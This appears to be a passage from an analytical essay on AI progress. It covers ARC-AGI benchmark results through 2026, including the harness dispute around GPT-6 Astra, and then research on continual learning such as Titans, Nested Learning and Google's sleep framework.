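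The scores supported him. GPT-3 got 0% on ARC in 2020 and GPT-4o got 5% in 2024, although models had improved greatly at almost everything else.

### o3

Six months after the interview, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the private puzzles within the $10,000 limit that Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, sets for computing costs. A version that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model had. He did not think o3 was an AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

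The comparison with GPT-4o slightly overstates the change, since OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April was also a different version, which scored 53% at its medium setting. Even so, a rise from 5% to more than 50% in about a year was much faster than any progress in the previous four years.

Chollet reconciled the result with his earlier view by guessing that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, much as AlphaZero searches through moves, which would make it a form of the program search he had recommended. OpenAI's researchers described it as a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out longer reasoning. If they are right, the weakness Chollet had identified was real, but fixing it did not require a new architecture. SemiAnalysis has made an unconfirmed claim that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o. If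 it is true, this is a nearly perfect example of extension, because the system that scored 5% and the system that scored 75.7% share the same pre-trained weights.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize had already been working on a harder set of puzzles, which it published in March 2025 as ARC-AGI-2. The original set became known as ARC-AGI-1. At least two people had solved each new puzzle within two attempts, while the released version of o3 scored under 3%.

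The foundation also ran a competition for small systems with a strict computing limit. ARC Prize reports that 1,455 teams entered in 2025 and that the best reached 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial models did better. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%, and a company called Poetiq had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without changing the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls Poetiq's method a refinement loop. Poetiq's software has a model propose a solution, tests it on the example pairs, reports the mistakes to the model and prompts it for a better one. A large part of the gain therefore came from this software.

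Some of the competition's prizewinners had little in common with the leading language models. ARC Prize gave its first prize for papers to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which has no pre-training and learns only from the puzzle it is solving, scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. Both beat GPT-4o's 5% on that test, but neither can do anything except ARC puzzles. A good ARC score therefore doesn't show breadth by itself, and it is impressive in a language model mainly because the same model can do so much else.

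At the end of 2025 ARC Prize ranked the arrival of reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, but still thought that AGI would need new ideas. It had also found a reason for caution about the scores. ARC puzzles reach a language model as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. Gemini 3 referred to the correct colours in its reasoning although it had not been given the mapping, so it must have learned it from ARC material in its training data. The format was therefore familiar to the model, though this does not mean that it had memorised the private puzzles.

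Scores on ARC-AGI-2 kept rising. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists its tests from June to November 2026, gives 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. The Decoder had described both versions of the test as effectively saturated by March, largely because of the software around the models.

### ARC-AGI-3

For the third version of its test, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid, without instructions. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC-AGI-3* that an agent has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves and plan its moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player uses controls to rotate and lengthen coloured arms.

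The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI system needed and squares the result. A system that takes 40 actions where a person took 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 200 gets 1%. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best of ten people who had never played the game as the comparison. This demanding standard makes a low score look worse than a simple count of finished levels would.

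All the leading models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The table follows the scores from there.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| Between May and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
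| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's own memory features |

The early rows are not perfectly comparable with the later ones. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize changed its standard prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting the model to carry information from one move to the next. The new prompt could have helped every model tested afterwards, though hardly enough to explain a rise from 1.5% to 62.7%.

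### What the two harnesses supply

ARC Prize had banned custom harnesses from its official scores because Chollet thought that an AGI should handle a new task without people preparing software for it. In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the standard harness was a handicap. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from any notes it had written. OpenAI ran the test with two of its ordinary settings switched on. One kept the reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarised the older part of a long session instead of cutting it off. The scores roughly tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

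ARC Prize replied that it used the same conditions for everyone so that the results would be comparable, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's objection was reasonable because a person playing one of these games remembers what they were just thinking, and testing a model without this memory measures something other than its ability to learn the game. OpenAI's settings also contain nothing specific to ARC, unlike a harness designed for these games. But ARC Prize's concern was reasonable too, because if each company can choose its own conditions, a higher score may not mean a better model.

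In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness keeps the original conditions, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds OpenAI's own features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tried every setting for how much the model reasons.

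| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and reasoning switched off did much better than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to retain, so the adapter's advantage in that row probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the session. A similar cause may explain why low effort did worse than no reasoning in the Standard column, since a model can keep visible working in its notes but loses hidden working.

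Press reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did too. The like-for-like change is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months and one the harness cannot explain. The remaining 37 points depend more on memory than on understanding, since the same model gained them as soon as it could keep its earlier work.

### How Astra played

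With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. Even so, ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it uses about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more, even after they had learned to finish the games.

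People still cost much less per game. ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's run at maximum effort with the adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 a game if the private set still contained the 55 games ARC Prize used for Opus 4.8.

Astra's notes are evidence about older disagreements. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. With PRO-LONG, another research group's harness, it could also run code. In the maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, another to deal with guards and a third to predict the patrols, and it checked those predictions against what happened.

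Marcus had argued that neural networks would fail after small changes unless researchers combined them with explicit symbols and rules. Astra did use explicit symbols and rules, but it wrote them itself, and the Standard harness gave it only a place to keep notes. Marcus could fairly say that symbols turned out to matter, but his proposal that people should build them into the system looks weaker. LeCun's complaint that agents based on language models go straight from a situation to an action does not describe Astra's play in PRO-LONG, because Astra predicted the results of its moves and searched among them. However, these games have exact rules and small boards, unlike physical settings such as a kitchen.

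### Results since October 2026

Other companies soon caught up. On ARC Prize's list, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% in November. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November. The list does not include the harness for each score, and its GPT-6 result is the one with the adapter, so these figures are not comparable with Astra's 62.7%.

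The rest of the list is less impressive. Inkling 2 Small, a small model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Mercury 3 Preview, from Inception, a developer of diffusion language models, scored 61.8% and 0.2%. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to handle new problems, more of that ability should have carried over to the ARC-AGI-3 games. Differences between harnesses may explain part of the gap, but the gap also fits Chollet's older warning that developers can make a system good at a familiar kind of task by training it for that task.

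GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but did not improve at everything. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that it interrupted long tasks with strange questions and repeated steps in circles. It scored 53 on one index of programming work, the same as GPT-6 Astra. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. User impressions are weak evidence, and satisfied users complain less, but the unchanged programming score is harder to dismiss.

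### Claims that AGI had arrived

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in March 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the physicist who coined the term "AGI" had both recently said that AGI was already here. At the time, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that untrained people could finish. Chollet said that any rapid improvement in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

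OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and its announcement highlighted the model's 99.9% ARC score. But OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which the ARC score does not measure. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the test it created to measure such work. The ARC score therefore does little to support the claim of an "AGI era" by OpenAI's own definition.

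ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone and "a noticeable step-function change" but declined to call the model an AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a narrow range of these skills, using games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize also believes an AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

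The organisers had stated the test's limits beforehand, so refusing to infer AGI from a pass was not moving the goalposts. Before Astra appeared, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the test, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a solved benchmark would not mean AGI, but an unsolved one would be good evidence against it. The test could therefore refute Huang's claim in March, but passing it in September could not confirm OpenAI's.

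A rule of this kind still needs a condition under which the answer would be yes. Chollet proposed one in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, which ordinary people also find hard. If the foundation cannot find another easy task that defeats the leading models, Chollet's criterion will be closer to being met than the foundation's cautious statements suggest.

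### What the companies have not disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architecture, number of weights or training data of their leading models. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-6 Astra started from an earlier model's weights or from a new round of pre-training, or how much of its training was reinforcement learning. ARC Prize could not inspect the reasoning that its adapter preserved between moves.

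This makes it hard to decide whether Astra is an extended system. DeepSeek's R1-Zero clearly is one, since anyone can compare its weights with V3-Base's, but it improved in mathematics and programming, where V3-Base already had some ability. Astra overcame a weakness that had looked much more basic, but outsiders cannot tell what it inherited. In both cases, developers trained a language model with reinforcement learning and let it write out its reasoning. That supports Christiano's view that known methods might go a long way and is strong evidence against Chollet's claim that work on language models led away from progress. It does not establish that any weights were carried over from GPT-4o to Astra.

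The missing information about training data matters as much. Chollet had predicted failure on unfamiliar problems, and ARC Prize keeps its test games private so that models cannot memorise them. But 25 games are public, and a company could generate thousands more like them. If OpenAI trained Astra on such games, its efficient play would partly reflect that practice, which counts against a system under Chollet's measure of intelligence. If it did not, Astra learned unfamiliar games about as quickly as people do, and Chollet's prediction failed outright.

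Astra kept what it learned only until the session ended. Its notes and stored reasoning covered one game at a time, and playing did not change its weights.

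## Learning that continues after training, 2025 to 2026

People who expect language models to grow into AGI and people who expect to replace them mostly agree that the models lack the ability to improve lastingly with practice, because their weights stay fixed after training. Hassabis counts this among the missing abilities. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of such learning is a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

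Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI gives ten points for storing new long-term memories: four for associating pieces of information, three for remembering the content of stories and conversations, and three for exact recall. GPT-5 got none of them, although it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that very long inputs can disguise this gap, and suggested filling it with a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights. Richard Sutton thinks the gap has a deeper cause.

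### Sutton's criticism and the "Era of Experience"

In an interview that Patel published in September 2025, Sutton argued that language models are the wrong starting point. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligent system learns by acting, observing what happens and adjusting, as animals do all their lives.
2. A language model learns what a person would say next, not what will happen in the world as a result of its own actions.
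3. It therefore has no goal outside the text. When it answers a user, nothing that follows counts as success or failure, so it has nothing to learn from.
4. Lasting learning needs a system designed for it from the start, with no separate training phase.

The third step is less convincing for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers. Patel raised their success in mathematics, and Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves. Sutton's complaint about frozen systems still applies to these models, because the rewards stop when training ends. When a released model solves a user's problem, its weights do not change.

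Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had described an alternative that April in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expected human text to run short as a source of improvement, and wanted agents that learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience. Such an agent would act on the world directly, not only through conversation, and its rewards would come from measurable results. For example, a health assistant's rewards could be based on a person's heart rate and sleep, and the person's feedback would determine which measurements count. They also argued that an agent trained to imitate the thinking of 300 years ago might reason about physics in Newton's terms, and that only contact with reality could correct it.

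### Pre-training as a starting point

The usual reply is that an agent can learn from experience and still start with what people have written. Patel pointed out that people also start with what others know. Nobody works out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, and young hunters copy their elders' methods before improving on them. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, compared pre-training to evolution. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has already shaped its brain, and pre-training is a crude way to give a network a similar advantage.

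AlphaZero could start from nothing because every game ends in a result, even if both sides play at random. An agent with random weights preparing a company's tax return would almost never produce a valid form, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Silver and Sutton's own example, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, supports this reply. It started from about 100,000 proofs based on human work and then generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

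Sutton accepted that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because researchers became committed to it. The game-playing programs provide some support for this. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, and OpenAI Five ended up weaker than a network trained from scratch. But a newer architecture explains part of AlphaGo Zero's lead, and OpenAI Five's inherited weights came from its own play, not from people. Neither case shows that pre-training prevents later learning from experience. A more immediate obstacle is that changing a trained network's weights can destroy what it has learned.

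### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem can occur in a network with a single weight, w. Suppose the loss on task A is (w − 2)² and the loss on task B is (w + 1)². Training on A sets w to 2, where A's loss is 0. Training on B then minimizes only B's loss, which moves w from 2 to −1. B's loss falls from 9 to 0, but A's loss rises from 0 to 9. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides the remedies into three groups, which can all be tried on this example:

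- *Replay* mixes old examples with the new ones. Training on both tasks equally gives w = 0.5 and a loss of 2.25 on each.
- *Regularisation* makes it costly to change weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If training on B also includes a penalty of 3(w − 2)², w settles at 1.25. A's loss is then only about 0.56, but B's is about 5.06.
- *Added capacity* gives the new task weights of its own. If w stays at 2 and task B uses w + u, setting u to −3 makes both losses 0.

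Adding capacity works best here, but the system has to recognise when to use u, and it needs more weights as the number of tasks grows. A large network is less constrained than this example, because some settings of its billions of weights may suit both tasks. However, ordinary training on B does not specifically favour those settings.

### Context, notes and weights

Suppose a model helping with a company's accounts learns that one customer pays in euros. If the fact is only in the model's context, the text it is currently processing, it disappears when the session ends. The harness can save the fact as a note and supply it again next time. Further training can instead change the model's weights so that it gets the currency right without a reminder.

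In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the case for relying on context. If an employee needs six months to become useful, a model might keep six months of work in its context. At 1,000 working hours and 250 words a minute, that is at most 15 million words, or around 20 million tokens. This is about twenty times what Nemotron 3 Super accepts, and it excludes everything the employee sees. A context of that size may be achievable, but the model would need the same text in every session and could lose its skill if the text were cut.

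Notes take up much less space, but the model has to choose well what to record. *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (Qubit, 2026) describes research in which Anthropic gave two models a folder for notes while they played the video game Pokémon Red. In about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 created 413 files containing nearly a million characters and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 wrote ten files with about 43,000 characters and won four. It recorded strategies and rules, but not facts it could always read off the screen. Fable 5 is a much newer model, so the difference in badges cannot be attributed to its notes alone.

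A second experiment better isolates the effect of the notes. Claude had written that a building at the entrance to a cave was on the far side of the mountain. It relied on this note, fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a process it calls dreaming, in which Claude pauses between sessions to compare its notes with the full log. Claude corrected the mistake, and with the new note it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. Its weights were the same throughout. This is useful learning of a kind, but it can preserve only what the model writes down, and the model must find and read the right note each time.

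### Titans

Google researchers have tried to put new memories into a model's weights. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a small neural network that acts as a memory and whose weights change while the system reads. Each token supplies a key and a value, as in ordinary attention, and the memory learns to produce the value when given the key.

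The size of each change depends on what they call surprise, which is how steeply the memory's error changes with its weights. Suppose that the memory is a single weight M, starting at 0, and a key of 1 arrives with a value of 4. The error is (M − 4)², with a slope of −8, and a step size of 0.25 raises M by 2. If the same pair arrives again, the slope is only −4 and M rises by 1. Familiar information therefore changes the memory less. The full rule is

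new M = old M + S, with S = η × previous S − θ × slope

where θ is the step size and η determines how much surprise carries over from the previous token. The carry-over helps the memory record what follows a surprising event, even if the later tokens are not surprising in themselves. A further term gradually erases old content.

However, storing information in weights does not make it permanent. The same group later classified this method as a kind of in-context learning, because the memory loses what it learned once the context is removed. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that the memory helped with long inputs that the system had to divide into chunks. But when the rest of the network was frozen, updating the memory was not enough for meaningful learning during use. This counts against the simplest form of extension, in which developers attach a memory to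 a finished model and leave the rest unchanged.

### Nested Learning and Hope

In November 2025, Google announced a broader approach. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. A transformer has only the fastest and slowest kinds. Its attention layers respond to every new token but retain nothing after the session, while the small networks between them keep what they learned in training and don't change afterwards.

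They replaced each of these small networks with a chain of networks that update at different intervals, for example after every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. If the text moves to a new subject, the fastest network adapts while the slower ones still hold the older material. Their full design, Hope, combines such a chain with a version of Titans that also learns how to change its own updates. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and adds only the chain.

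To test continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues adapted existing Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, rather than building a new model. They used the trained small networks as the starting point for the chain, then trained the result on 15 billion more tokens, about a thousandth of what the larger Llama model had already trained on. The converted models learned to sort text into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. They did better than the same Llama models given the extra training but no chain, and better than elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method from DeepMind.

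The researchers also taught models to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their pre-training. When an ordinary model learned the two languages one after the other, it lost nearly everything it had gained. A version with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning each language separately.

The full Hope design had to be trained from random weights. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, it averaged 58.0% on common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for an improved transformer and 56.8% for Titans. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* calls the margin over rival models small. Hope was much worse than a transformer at finding exact details in long texts, including those of 16,000 tokens.

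| Model, trained from scratch | Finding one long identifier (%) | Finding the right item among several (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 40.8 | 61.4 |
| Hope-Attention | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Titans | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Hope | 24.8 | 14.8 |

Hope-Attention did about as well as the transformer, so the loss came from replacing attention, not from the chain of memories. Companies that build hybrids have kept some attention layers for much the same reason.

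### The sleep framework

A chain of this kind still has a fixed capacity, and Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Language Models Need Sleep* that it only postpones forgetting. Their method adds capacity during periods when the model receives no new input. The paper dates from June 2026, although an earlier version had been public since September 2025. Google Research presented the method to a wider audience in *The sleep framework* on 27 October 2026.

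The first stage, consolidation, moves knowledge from a fast memory to a slower one before the fast one changes:

1. The procedure calculates the fast memory's next update but does not apply it yet.
2. It switches on a small set of spare weights in the slower memory and freezes all the others.
3. It trains the spare weights so that the model, with the update applied, behaves as it did before the update. The old version acts as the teacher and the new, slightly larger version as the student. The student also earns rewards for continuing the teacher's sample texts accurately.
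4. It applies the update and clears the temporary weights in the fast memory, which can then be used again.

This resembles the extra weight u in the example above. Old knowledge is safe because training cannot change the weights that hold it. But the slowest memory has no slower one to pass its contents to, so it must keep growing or eventually overwrite something. The spare weights are also part of the model from the beginning, so their number is limited.

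In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently learned. While writing, it adds a randomly chosen set of weights to the ones it would normally use, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. The procedure keeps the texts that would change the weights most, along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy improves on a test, the model is rewarded for writing that text. Google's dreaming changes the model's weights, unlike Anthropic's, which changes notes. The researchers describe the procedure as working without human supervision, although someone has to supply the test.

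### What sleep added

The clearest measurements come from questions about short encyclopedia passages. The model had to answer from its weights, without the passage in its context. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training text | 46.7 | 43.2 |
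| Sleep with an ordinary transformer | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep with four speeds of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the improvement depends on dreaming, which builds on SEAL. The full method beat SEAL by three points, or about 29 of the 974 questions on the 200 passages. The model still got more than half of the questions wrong. It learned all 200 passages in a single training run, so this test measures how well facts get into the weights, not whether the model retains them after later learning.

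The other results are harder to interpret. Sleep raised Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% for a standard form of reinforcement learning. Without the added capacity, the score still reached 78.2%. On AIME 2025, the gain was less than a point. These gains come from better training and do not require the model to keep learning while in use.

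On ARC puzzles, sleep scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%. Behrouz and colleagues tested a small Llama model on eight puzzles, after removing those that such a model could not solve under standard settings. With five attempts at each puzzle, the scores amount to 32 and 29 successes out of 40. Forty attempts are far too few to establish which method is better.

The sleep paper also repeated the experiment with Manchu and Kalamang, where more consolidation stages led to less forgetting. However, *Nested Learning* uses the names Hope-1, Hope-2 and Hope-3 for models with different numbers of memory levels, while the sleep paper uses them for different numbers of consolidation stages. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the result comes from sleep and how much from the chain of memories it relies on.

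Two languages also make a very short test. In a common way of scoring longer ones, a model learns T tasks in order and researchers calculate

average change = Σ (final score on task i − score on task i just after learning it) ÷ (T − 1)

over all the tasks except the last. If a model scores 80 on a first task and 60 on a second just after learning each, then 74 and 57 after a third, the average change is (−6 − 3)/2, or −4.5. A value near zero means little forgetting, but a model that never learns anything also gets zero. A useful test therefore has to report how well the model learned each task, and preferably whether earlier tasks made later ones easier. An employee who learns on the job needs all of this over hundreds of tasks, and none of Google's experiments comes close to that length.

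Search Engine Journal noted that nobody outside the team had replicated the sleep results, and that Google had announced no plans to use the method in its products. The paper reports the computation required only in relative terms. Sleep took four times as much computation as ordinary further training for the same number of steps, but ordinary training needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores.

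### What could be added to a trained model

The Google papers allow a fairly direct comparison between extension and replacement, because the researchers used both.

| System | Starting weights | What happened to the earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | Random | A trainable memory joined attention over a limited stretch of text |
| Hope-Attention, in the continual-learning tests | Llama 3 | Attention stayed, and the small networks became memories with different speeds |
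| Full Hope | Random | A self-modifying memory replaced attention |
| Sleep, in the mathematics and ARC tests | Qwen3 and Llama models | The pre-trained model stayed, with spare weights and a new training procedure |

The best evidence for lasting learning comes from the systems built on pre-trained models. This is evidence against the last step of Sutton's argument, since at least a limited form of continual learning did not require starting from scratch. It doesn't show that starting from scratch would do worse, because nobody has trained a full Hope model on anything like the data used to train Llama 3, and its designers did not compare it with a converted model of the same size on the same continual-learning tests.

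Much of Sutton's criticism also still applies to the systems in these experiments. They learned from passages, translation examples and sets of problems that researchers had chosen. They did not act in the world, discover that a plan had failed and remember the lesson months later, as Silver and Sutton's proposed agents or a useful human employee would have to do.

Even a method that worked might not reach users quickly. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said that Google's Nested Learning results did not solve the problem of forgetting, and that people trust current systems partly because their weights are fixed: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that learned from each customer could behave differently for each one, and its developer would have to retest it after every change. Notes avoid some of this difficulty because a person can read them and delete mistakes.
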